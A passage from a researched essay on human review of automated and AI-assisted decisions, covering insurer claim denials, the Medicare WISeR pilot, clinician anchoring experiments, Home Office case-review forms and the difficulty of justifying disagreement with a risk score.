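The US health insurer Cigna shows how little time a review can take when nobody limits the number of cases. Its PxDx system checked whether the tests and procedures on a claim were ones the company accepted for the diagnosis. If they weren't, the system marked the claim for denial, and Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches. ProPublica, which reviewed internal records with The Capitol Forum, reported that the doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the invented clinic's reviewers would finish their list in under two and a half minutes. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would leave less than ten seconds per claim even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days.

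Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that these reviews take place after treatment, so they determine who pays and don't stop anyone receiving care. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they did use the system for quick denials. The Hospitalist reported that two members have since sued the company in California, alleging that it failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

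If the former employees are right, PxDx reviews were cursory from the start. Alan Muney, the doctor who led its development, told ProPublica that requiring doctors to review each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more of them. Having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before denying it, as was usual, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. PxDx made those denials cheap by having doctors sign them without reading the claims. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared PxDx cases. Other insurers have set targets based on the prediction itself, as with the nH Predict algorithm for nursing-home stays.

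Patients also choose cases for review when they appeal. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, whose blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, did appeal. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Van Terheyden is a physician, and most patients with a $350 bill would be less able to argue their case.

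Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, is now testing an arrangement with a review that is stronger on paper. In *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, announced a six-year pilot starting in January 2026. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), requires doctors in six states to get approval before they give certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, explains that a technology company's AI assesses each request, and if it recommends refusal, a clinician at the company must review the case manually. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* quotes CMS's assurance that licensed clinicians determine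 every recommendation not to pay.

This is a reasonable way to choose cases, because the clinicians read the decisions that could deprive a patient of treatment, whereas a wrong approval mainly costs money. However, the clinicians' employers receive a share of the spending they avert, according to Jones Day's *Coming January 2026 CMS Launches AI Program to Screen Prior Authorization Requests* (2025), so a clinician who reverses a refusal costs the employer money. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* also say that clinicians with heavy workloads often defer to the AI.

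In the pilot's first six months, visits for the steroid injections fell by 15% relative to other states and visits for the other targeted services by 19.5%, according to a *JAMA* research letter summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Either good or cursory review could produce a fall like this. To show which kind took place, CMS would have to publish how long clinicians spend on each proposed refusal, how many they reverse and how many of the refusals they upheld were correct.

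People outside the process can find it hard to tell whether a review happened at all. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful spinal condition, was refused an injection three times and believed that no person had been involved. A clinician should have reviewed all three refusals under CMS's rules.

The clinicians are probably under time pressure, though nobody has shown how much it affects their reading. Medicare promised decisions within 72 hours, but a policy director at the Washington State Medical Association told Knowles that some people had waited four weeks or more. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that some of the companies were still adding features in the spring, months after the launch. According to records the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained, CMS asked at least four of the six companies for information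 or a plan to correct problems within three months.

### How other clinical meetings use an hour

Mental health services have had too little time to discuss every patient at length for decades. In collaborative care, a way of treating depression in general practice, a care manager keeps in touch with patients and reviews the caseload with a psychiatrist every week. A full-time care manager commonly has 50 to 100 patients, and the session usually lasts an hour or two. An hour divided equally among 60 patients would allow one minute each, so the two work from a register that shows each patient's latest symptom score and spend the time on new patients and those who aren't getting better.

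The method has good evidence behind it. In the IMPACT trial, which Jürgen Unützer and colleagues published in 2002, 45% of older patients in collaborative care had at least halved their depressive symptoms after a year, compared with 19% in usual care. The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much the weekly session contributed. The arrangement also has an advantage over the invented clinic, because the care manager has spoken to the patients and can mention something the symptom score missed.

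The child protection teams that discussed up to four referrals an hour had at least 15 minutes for each. Hospital meetings often move faster. Observers for Cancer Research UK's *Meeting patients' needs* (2017) timed discussions in British cancer teams, where specialists meet to agree on treatment, and found an average of 3.2 minutes per patient. The Duke team that discussed patients with probable arterial disease took about three minutes per patient.

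Five minutes per case therefore isn't too long, and it may be too short if the reviewers first open the record in the meeting. The Duke team relied on a preliminary screen, and in a cancer meeting someone has normally examined the patient and read the scans beforehand. If the invented clinic's students prepared the 12 cases in advance, the three reviewers could spend their five minutes discussing the disagreement instead of finding the right page.

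### How AI developers arrange physician review

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google study in which physicians reviewed an AI system's work without meeting the patient. The system, g-AMIE, used text chat to interview actors playing patients, without giving them medical advice. It then drafted a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and a plan. An experienced primary care physician later read both alongside the full transcript and could edit any part of the note. The physician then either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

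The review took about 60% as much of the physician's time as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That is a useful saving, but an organisation that expects review to take almost no time will allow too little for it.

Even with that much time, the reviewers added little to the diagnoses. Across 60 scenarios, their edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in four, made it worse in 13 and left it unchanged in 43. They approved the message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent physicians judged that in most cases the reviewers had not edited the notes appropriately. Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians, who were using an unfamiliar workflow. The reviewers also had only the transcript and the note, so extra time was of limited use because they had no more information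 about the patient than the AI had.

Akido Labs, a Californian health company, uses a similar arrangement with real patients, which MIT Technology Review described in September 2025. A medical assistant sits with the patient and asks questions generated by a system called ScopeAI. ScopeAI then suggests diagnoses and treatment, and a doctor approves or corrects them afterwards. Akido requires the correct diagnosis to be among the system's top three suggestions at least 92% of the time. For up to 8% of patients, a doctor who picks the best of the three suggestions will pick a wrong one. To get these cases right, the doctor has to think of a diagnosis that isn't on the list, often without having met the patient.

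Akido says the arrangement lets its doctors see several times as many patients. The 40% time saving in Google's study would let a physician see about 1.7 times as many (1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Google measured against slow text consultations. But if doctors do see several times as many patients, that raises the question of how long they spend on each one.

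### Planned reduction and unplanned decline

Reviewing less over time can be reasonable, and Utah has published an unusually explicit plan for doing so. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has the same three stages as the Legion Health pilot. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in advance, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then a monthly sample, in this case 5–10% of renewals. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office promises that clinical pilots will move out of close supervision "on evidence, not on schedule", and that a company that misses a benchmark will not advance.

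The state has already made the plan stricter. Doctronic can renew 192 drugs, so the original plan's 250 patients would have averaged 1.3 per drug. Each group of medications must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move.

If physicians find no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate is unlikely to be above about one in 83, though it could still plausibly be one in 100. At a true rate of r, the chance of seeing no serious errors in 250 cases is (1 − r)^250, which falls to 5% when r is about 1.2%. With 1,250 cases and no serious errors, the limit drops to about one in 400. Both limits assume that the physicians catch every serious error they see. By the state's update after about three months, Doctronic had rated the risk in each reported disagreement between its AI and the physicians. None exceeded "minor-to-moderate", according to the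 Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, warning that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state declined, mainly because a physician still reviewed every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That answer is fair for now, but it will no longer hold once the first group of drugs advances to monthly sampling. Physicians would then never see 90–95% of the wrong renewals unless the AI flagged them for review or a patient or pharmacist asked for one. By then the state will need to show that the earlier reviews were good enough to justify doing fewer.

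Review can shrink to the same number of cases as under a planned reduction without anyone having decided on it. At the invented clinic, a new service might add 60 decisions a week, and the senior clinician might start leaving after 40 minutes. If the three still went through 12 cases, each case would get three minutes and 20 seconds. The weekly form would now list 180 decisions and still be marked "reviewed" at the top, but nobody would have any evidence that the system had become safer.

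A clinic can guard against this with a few written rules. It should set a minimum time per case and require reviewers to read fewer cases when time is short, instead of reading the same number faster. Someone other than the reviewers and their budget holder should approve any lasting reduction in the review, on stated evidence, and should say in advance what result would restore the full review. The form should list unread cases as unread, which in an ordinary week at the invented clinic would be 108 of the 120.

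## Reading the case before or after seeing the score

After the invented clinic chooses its 12 cases and sets aside five minutes for each, it has to decide what the reviewers see first. If the screen opens with a score of 12% and the word "refuse", they will read the notes with the system's answer already in mind. The clinic could instead use an independent first reading, in which each reviewer reads the case and writes down a decision before the score appears.

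The main reason to hide the score is anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they see. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, volunteers watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% if the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% if it stopped at 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. A patient's score carries information, so it should influence reviewers, but a reviewer who sees it first can't easily tell which part of their opinion came from the notes.

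A reviewer who reads the case before seeing the score can use the score to update their own judgement rather than replace it. If they have written "needs a place" and then see a risk of 4%, they should become less sure and go back to the record to find out why the two differ.

A reviewer's agreement is also better evidence that a decision is right if they haven't seen the score. At eight a week, the clinic reviews 120 cases with conflicting notes in 15 weeks, and about 30 of those decisions are wrong. Suppose a reviewer who can't see the score agrees with six of the 30 wrong decisions and 81 of the 90 right ones. Only 7% of the decisions they agree with (6 of 87) are wrong. If the same reviewer sees the score first and leans towards it, they might agree with 21 wrong decisions and 86 right ones. Then 20% of the decisions they agree with (21 of 107) are wrong, which is not much better than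 the 25% before review.

### An experiment with a failing system

These numbers hold only if people who judge first keep to their judgement when the system is wrong. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers said the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations to get worse after every ten sounds.

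Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others first listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence. After seeing the recommendation, they could replay the recording and change their answer.

| Sounds | Recommendations that were right | Final answers that were right (both groups) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | More than 60%, but fewer than without help |
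| 21–30 | 50% | More than 50%, but fewer than without help |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58% |

Performance without help was measured from the first answers of participants who judged each case before seeing the system's answer. On average, participants would have done better to copy the system in the first block and ignore it in the other three.

In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, so participants were right only when they rejected it. Those who saw the recommendation first were right 65% of the time, compared with 52%, close to chance, for those who judged first. The judge-first group's initial answers were more accurate than their final ones, because each time they changed an answer to match the system, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

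The experiment does not support the idea that judging first protects people from a failing system, but it does not show that judging first does harm either. Accuracy varied so much between participants that the 13-point gap has a standard error of about seven points, so on its own it could be chance. Over all 40 sounds, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants, three from each group, mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said that its reliability had declined.

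The most important finding for a weekly review is that participants who judged first lost confidence in the answers they gave before seeing the recommendation, even though those answers stayed about as accurate throughout. Their confidence had dropped significantly by the third block, whereas trust in the system did not drop significantly until the fourth. They seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the system. If they repeatedly disagreed with a system they believed was 96% accurate, it was reasonable to suspect their own hearing. Reviewers at a clinic could easily reason the same way, especially if they seldom learn how their cases turned out.

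People may still follow bad advice even when they trust it less. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but accepted half of the wrong ones.

Schlicker and colleagues call their interpretation of the confidence result tentative, and the experiment has other limits. Participants worked in a quiet room on one narrow task, with no patient to examine and no other clinical information. The system always declined in the same order, so fatigue or practice might explain part of the pattern. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra clue to the fault, so they can't separate the effects of the mismatch and the bad recommendations. Real faults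 are often subtler than a fall to 0%, and reviewers with other work waiting would probably find them harder to notice.

### Why judging first looked better in other studies

An independent first reading is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Much of the optimism about it comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after answering on their own, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The researchers report these three designs together.

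| What participants saw | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion after cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate when the AI was wrong. But participants still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI, just as the heart-sound participants did worse than their own first answers. Forcing made almost no difference over all questions combined because, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out, it makes people less willing to accept good advice as well as bad.

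The two experiments therefore disagree less than their main results suggest, and differences between the tasks may explain the remaining disagreement. When the simulated AI overlooked rice on a plate, anyone who looked at the photograph could see it. A faint heart murmur is much harder to be sure of, so a listener has weaker grounds for disagreeing with a system whose reported accuracy is 96%. The meal experiment also can't isolate the effect of answering first, though the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

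Veterinary radiologists are a closer comparison because they were doing their normal work. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 of them to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each. A red triangle appeared beside a finding if the AI's confidence in it was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who judged first reported 25% and 40%. The AI was almost equally confident on either side of the threshold, so much of the larger jump must come from the triangle. The effect was weak for life-threatening findings, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over them.

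Those who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. That was about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. These specialists, with a median of nine years' experience, kept most of their first readings, whereas the mostly junior participants in the heart-sound experiment often gave theirs up. Neither the specialists nor the junior participants made good use of the system's output to update their first readings.

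Whether judging first pays off depends on how often the system is wrong. On the findings with the clearest right answers, radiologists who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they scored 94% and the others 96%. So judging first gained four points on the AI's errors and lost two points on everything else. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, the average change in accuracy is

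4e − 2(1 − e) = 6e − 2 points

This is above zero only if e is more than one-third. In the invented clinic's cases with conflicting notes, where a quarter of the decisions are wrong, judging first would lower accuracy by half a point. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the exact break-even point is unreliable, but the same reasoning applies to any good system. The clinic might still benefit if the errors it caught were the more harmful ones.

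A trial in human medicine fits this pattern. In a 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomised 70 physicians to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4, now an old model, either before or after working through difficult written cases. Physicians who consulted it first scored 85% and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians without AI scored 75%. The group that consulted the chatbot first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points. The chatbot alone scored about as well as either group, so seeing its answers early carried little risk.

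In the same trial, the chatbot also anchored on the physicians' answers. Physicians who assessed the case first then pasted their answers into the chatbot, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. Its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of a small sample of these cases, compared with 3% of cases in which it had not seen a physician's answers. A clinic whose score comes from a language model should therefore keep reviewers' opinions out of the model's input until it has produced the score. Otherwise a reviewer may mistake a repetition of their own opinion for an independent one.

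### Explanations shown with the score

Explanations may not help reviewers spot bad scores, though many developers hope they will, because a poor reason should reveal a wrong answer. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with hospital clinicians, who made diagnoses from written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model made the clinicians less accurate. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

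Later studies suggest that explanations affect how people feel more than what they decide. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use an AI system that recommended sepsis treatments. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI but did not make them agree with it more often. The right treatment for sepsis is often unknown, so the researchers couldn't check whether the extra confidence was deserved. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians a risk score with charts and a written rationale. Their confidence rose and the work felt easier, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Both studies are small, but a recent review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also concludes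 that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

Greater confidence without greater accuracy makes a weekly review worse, because a reviewer who feels surer of a wrong decision has less reason to open the notes.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* gives a more hopeful account, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. If so, the most useful explanations are those a reviewer can check quickly. A bar chart showing that "prior utilisation" lowered the score by 11 points gives a reviewer nothing to compare with the record. "No hospital admissions in the past year; data from 3 March" is easy to check, and a discharge letter from April would show that the score is out of date. Such explanations help catch the first two errors on the invented clinic's list,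 wrong values and recent events. They can't reveal a decisive fact that the score has no input for, and reviewers should see them only after first reading the case, because explanations can anchor reviewers too.

### What the first reading leaves behind

The clinic can't count on an independent first reading to improve its decisions. It also takes time, though perhaps not much. The veterinary radiologists averaged just over three minutes per X-ray in either order. In the chatbot trial, judging first added about a minute to cases that took ten to eleven minutes, but that difference could be due to chance. If writing down a first decision adds 30 seconds per case, the clinic's reviewers will get through ten or eleven cases in the hour instead of 12.

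There may be a benefit for patients' trust. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that people reading about imaginary consultations disliked doctors' use of diagnostic AI, but not if the doctor had formed an opinion first. The better reason to accept the cost is that a first reading preserves disagreements that would otherwise vanish:

| First reading | Score's decision | Final decision | What happened |
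|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | The reviewer agreed independently |
| Give a place | Refuse | Give a place | The reviewer overrode the score |
| Give a place | Refuse | Refuse | The reviewer disagreed, then gave way |

Without the first column, the top and bottom rows look identical. The reviewer in the bottom row may have been right to defer to the score, but nobody can check later unless the form records that they did.

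The first reading has to include a decision about the patient's care as well as an opinion about their condition. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists read breast images alongside risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. Even when they had put the image in the right diagnostic category, they changed the patient's management to follow a wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases, which a form that recorded only the category would not have shown.

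Reviewers who change their minds after seeing the score should write down why. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainees who reassessed their own mammogram readings after seeing an AI's output. Some changed their diagnostic category, often because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mostly did so because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. At the clinic, a written explanation would show whether the reviewer had a good reason to accept the score, such as having missed the fall in March, or simply deferred to it because it was "probably right".

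Hiding the score takes some care, because it may also appear at the top of the patient's chart or in a letter already sent. Someone other than the reviewers should pick the cases and shuffle them. Otherwise the reviewers will know which eight cases were chosen because their notes conflict with the decision, and can work out the decision from the notes.

First readings can also expose a failing system when the reviewers don't notice the failure. Suppose that 75% of the first answers in the heart-sound experiment were right in every block, and that people's mistakes were independent of the system's. In the first block, a first answer would conflict with the recommendation if the person was wrong and the system right, or the reverse, which would happen 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 30% of the time. In the next three blocks, the rate would be 45%, 50% and 75%. Even someone who couldn't hear a murmur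 could detect the change by counting conflicts. At 12 cases a week, a rise from 30% to 45% would take about a month to stand out from chance.

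## Justifying a disagreement with a number

Counting how often reviewers disagree with a score can expose a failing system, but it doesn't help the patient under review. To help that patient, a reviewer who disagrees has to override the score, which takes more work than agreeing. At the invented clinic, a reviewer ticks a box to agree that a patient should not get a place, but one who disagrees has to persuade the other two people in the room, write down the reasons and perhaps defend them months later.

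A reviewer who agrees with a score has also made a decision, and it could be just as wrong as a decision to disagree. But nobody asks that reviewer for a reason, because "risk 22%, threshold 30%" already looks like one, even if the system calculated the risk from a blood test taken last spring. In practice, people expect an objection to look as firm as the number it disputes, so they treat "I think she needs a place" as mere opinion. Much of what clinicians notice doesn't look as firm as a number.

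In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a hospital physician describes this pressure to justify doing nothing after an alert. He has seen colleagues start antibiotics because an alert flagged a possible infection, even though the clinical picture did not clearly support one. Each decision was defensible on its own, which makes the pattern hard to spot.

### How a form can favour agreement

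The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend migrants for enforcement action, such as preparations for removal from the country. The tool applies fixed rules to case records and involves no machine learning. The campaign group Privacy International obtained the training manuals through freedom of information requests and used them in a complaint to the data protection regulator, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025). In several versions of the tool, the two choices work like this:

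| | Accept the recommendation | Reject the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | None | Required, from a drop-down menu, with optional free text |
| Time to change one's mind | 5 days | 20 days |
| Further work | Enter the action in the main casework system | Update other systems so that the case does not come back |

The first row clearly favours acceptance. The second probably does too, since staff have four times as long to reverse a rejection, although an accepted case must eventually move on to the next step. The third is roughly even.

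According to the manuals, the Home Office collects staff's reasons for rejecting recommendations to find faults in its rules and data. This is sensible, but it reveals only the faults that staff catch, because those who accept a bad recommendation give no reason.

The Home Office says that IPIC only suggests which case to look at next. It also says that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The regulator, the ICO, accepted this account in its *Decision notice* (2024), but it was ruling on which documents the Home Office had to release and did not test how carefully staff review cases. A news search in October 2026 found no ruling on Privacy International's later complaint.

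The Home Office's evaluation found that staff accepted more recommendations than under the previous system, possibly because the rules picked better cases or because staff questioned them less. It also found that staff chose "reason not listed" disproportionately often when they rejected a recommendation. A compulsory menu of reasons therefore adds work to every rejection, and the organisation may still learn very little from it.

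A form can also leave out the option a reviewer wants. Privacy International describes a second Home Office tool, for reviewing people who wear GPS ankle tags. The tool could recommend keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracker, but not ending the tracking, and the review forms had no standard text for ending it. The Home Office says staff used the tool in every review over about three months in 2023. They carried out 1,768 reviews in that period and ended tracking in about 16 (0.9%). Continuing may have been right in some of the other cases, but a reviewer who wanted to end the tracking had to work around the form.

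### Why people rely on numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that people turn to numbers when outsiders distrust their judgement. Objectivity, he wrote, "lends authority to officials who have very little of their own". An official who refuses an application because of a formula hardly seems to have made a decision, so critics have less to attack. Porter contrasted nineteenth-century British actuaries, who had enough standing to resist pressure to spell out how they reached their decisions, with twentieth-century American accountants, who did not. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Triple Canopy, he said that there is power in having the authority to depart from the rules.

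If Porter is right, we would expect reviewers with high standing to override a score fairly freely, and those with low standing to rely on it for protection. Some evidence from hospitals fits this. In a 2005 study of how ward staff report that a patient is getting worse, Tom Andrews and Heather Waterman found that nurses were most effective at getting doctors to come when they had figures to quote, such as an early warning score. The nurses often knew already that something was wrong, and quoting a number gave them the authority to say so.

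Other evidence fits less well. Porter's officials adopted numbers to protect themselves, whereas clinicians often receive a score they never asked for, and it can weaken their authority. Doctors are also a secure profession by most standards, and by Porter's account they kept their freedom to judge individual patients even after regulators imposed statistical tests on new drugs. If professional standing alone determined how comfortable people are overriding a score, doctors would be at ease doing so, but many are not.

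The theory works better if it takes the audience into account. Porter (1996) argues in *Culture of Objectivity* that private, unspoken knowledge works best within close-knit groups, while explicit, impersonal reasoning suits larger audiences outside them. A doctor has to satisfy both audiences. A close colleague may accept "I've seen this before, and it's nothing", but a court or a complaints panel probably won't.

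### General practitioners and a score they didn't ask for

For *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians’ understanding of risk and uncertainty*, Burns, Shephard and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine general practitioners (GPs) in Cornwall, England, four of them still in training. Each GP thought aloud through three written cases that looked low-risk and settled on a cautious plan without sending the patient to hospital. The researchers then revealed a worrying result that the GP had not requested: an early warning score suggesting sepsis, a blood test suggesting a clot in the lung, or a risk estimate for lung cancer. The researchers had chosen conditions too urgent for a wait-and-see approach, so the GPs had to act on the result or disregard it.

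The consultation became about the unrequested result. One GP said it hadn't changed the likely diagnosis but "still changes how you feel about the consultation". Another said responding to it felt mechanical and defensive. If they did nothing, the GPs felt they had to justify it to the patient, their peers and the wider system that would judge them if they turned out to be wrong.

Peers were the easiest to satisfy. Several GPs discussed such cases with a colleague, partly for reassurance and partly so they could record in the notes that someone else had agreed. They have some reason to do this under English law, because a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way.

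The wider system worried them more. One case involved a score of 5 on NEWS2, which adds up points for abnormal pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs. A GP pointed out that the patient might turn out to have sepsis whether or not anyone had calculated the score, but that once the 5 was in the notes, whoever read them later "would have something to say about that". The physician who replies to the first one in The Hospitalist sees the same record as a strength, since it shows when someone raised a concern and lets the hospital learn from it. The record can be used for both criticism and learning, and a clinician who fears criticism will be less willing to override the score.

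One GP admitted treating patients more defensively if they seemed likely to sue, even though this wasn't clinically right. The decision to override a score therefore depended partly on the patient's manner.

Some of the GPs who resisted the score gave better reasons than others. One looked at its components and suggested that the patient might always have slightly low blood pressure and a slightly fast pulse, in which case the points would be weak evidence of how the patient was that day. That is a good reason, because anyone can check it against earlier readings. Another objected that the score had not been validated in general practice. This may be a good argument for not using the score at all, but it applies to every patient and so can't justify an exception for one.

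Burns and colleagues designed the cases so that the result would conflict with the GP's plan, and there were no real patients whose outcomes could show whether the GP or the result was right. Some participants already knew the interviewer. The study shows what overriding feels like to these nine doctors, but it can't show how often fear changes decisions. It also doesn't support one GP's claim that a good clinical discussion beats any risk score "hands down", which contradicts most of the research since Meehl.

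### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed

Experiments in the United States suggest that the fear is partly justified. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 adults to imagine they were jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For each condition, the scan and the harm to the patient were the same whether or not an AI system had detected it. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50% sided with the patient. When the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed, 73% did. For the lung cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%.

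Participants were more lenient when the researchers also told them how often the AI raised false alarms. A doctor who overrides an alert could therefore record its false alarm rate along with the clinical reason.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which 2,000 adults judged doctors who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. They showed no comparable leniency toward doctors who rejected an AI's advice to depart from standard care.

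These participants read short summaries online, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate with other jurors. The results also provide little evidence about Cornwall, because judges in England decide medical negligence cases without a jury. Agreeing with the AI protected doctors less than a nervous doctor might expect, since at least half of the participants still sided with the patient when the AI had missed the problem too.

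In a weekly review, fear of blame makes reviewers careful about overriding high scores but gives them little reason to question low ones. The doctors in the radiology experiment got into trouble for dismissing a warning, which at the invented clinic corresponds to taking a place away from a patient with a high score. A reviewer who gives a place to a patient with a low score wastes some money at worst and is unlikely to be sued for it. But leaving a low score alone also feels safe, because the reviewer has followed the score. On the clinic's figures, wrongly refusing a place does nine times as much harm as wrongly giving one.

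### An engineer who couldn't quantify his concern

Engineers lost this kind of argument on the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986. Those at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in the forecast cold because they feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen and let hot gas through. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission that someone asked him to quantify his concern. He couldn't, because he lacked the data, but he said he knew that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch. A seal failed, and the seven crew members died.

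Boisjoly also testified that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they felt they had to prove that it wasn't. A reviewer faces much the same burden of proof when a decision based on a score stands by default.

The comparison is limited. NASA had no automated score for the engineers to override, and the people on the call were under commercial and schedule pressures that few clinics face. People also remember the case because the engineer was right. Vague worries that come to nothing don't lead to inquiries, so the Challenger case can't show how often people should act on them.

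The case suggests asking "What did you observe, and how does it compare with cases where nothing went wrong?" instead of "Can you put a number on it?" The engineers could have answered most of that question from the company's own records. When the commission later compared all the earlier flights, it found that the seals had shown signs of damage on all four of the coldest launches but on only three of about 20 warmer ones. The engineers had concentrated on the flights with damage, where the pattern was much less clear.

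### When clinical intuition deserves weight

Clinical intuition is mostly recognizing patterns learned from experience. A nurse who has watched hundreds of patients deteriorate feels uneasy about a patient who resembles them before working out why. The psychologist Gary Klein described experienced neonatal intensive care nurses who could spot babies with dangerous infections before blood tests confirmed them. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. When researchers took them through particular cases, the nurses identified specific signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

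Klein admired expert intuition and Daniel Kahneman distrusted it, so they spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that intuition deserves trust when both the setting contains regular signs of what is going to happen and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The person's confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel equally sure when neither condition holds.

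Such a feeling can be a useful warning. In *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012), Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues followed 3,369 children whom Belgian doctors, mostly GPs, had examined and judged not seriously ill. Six of them later needed hospital treatment for a serious infection. The doctors had recorded a feeling that something was wrong, despite their own assessment, in two of those six and in 44 of the other 3,363, so the feeling was about 25 times as common among the six.

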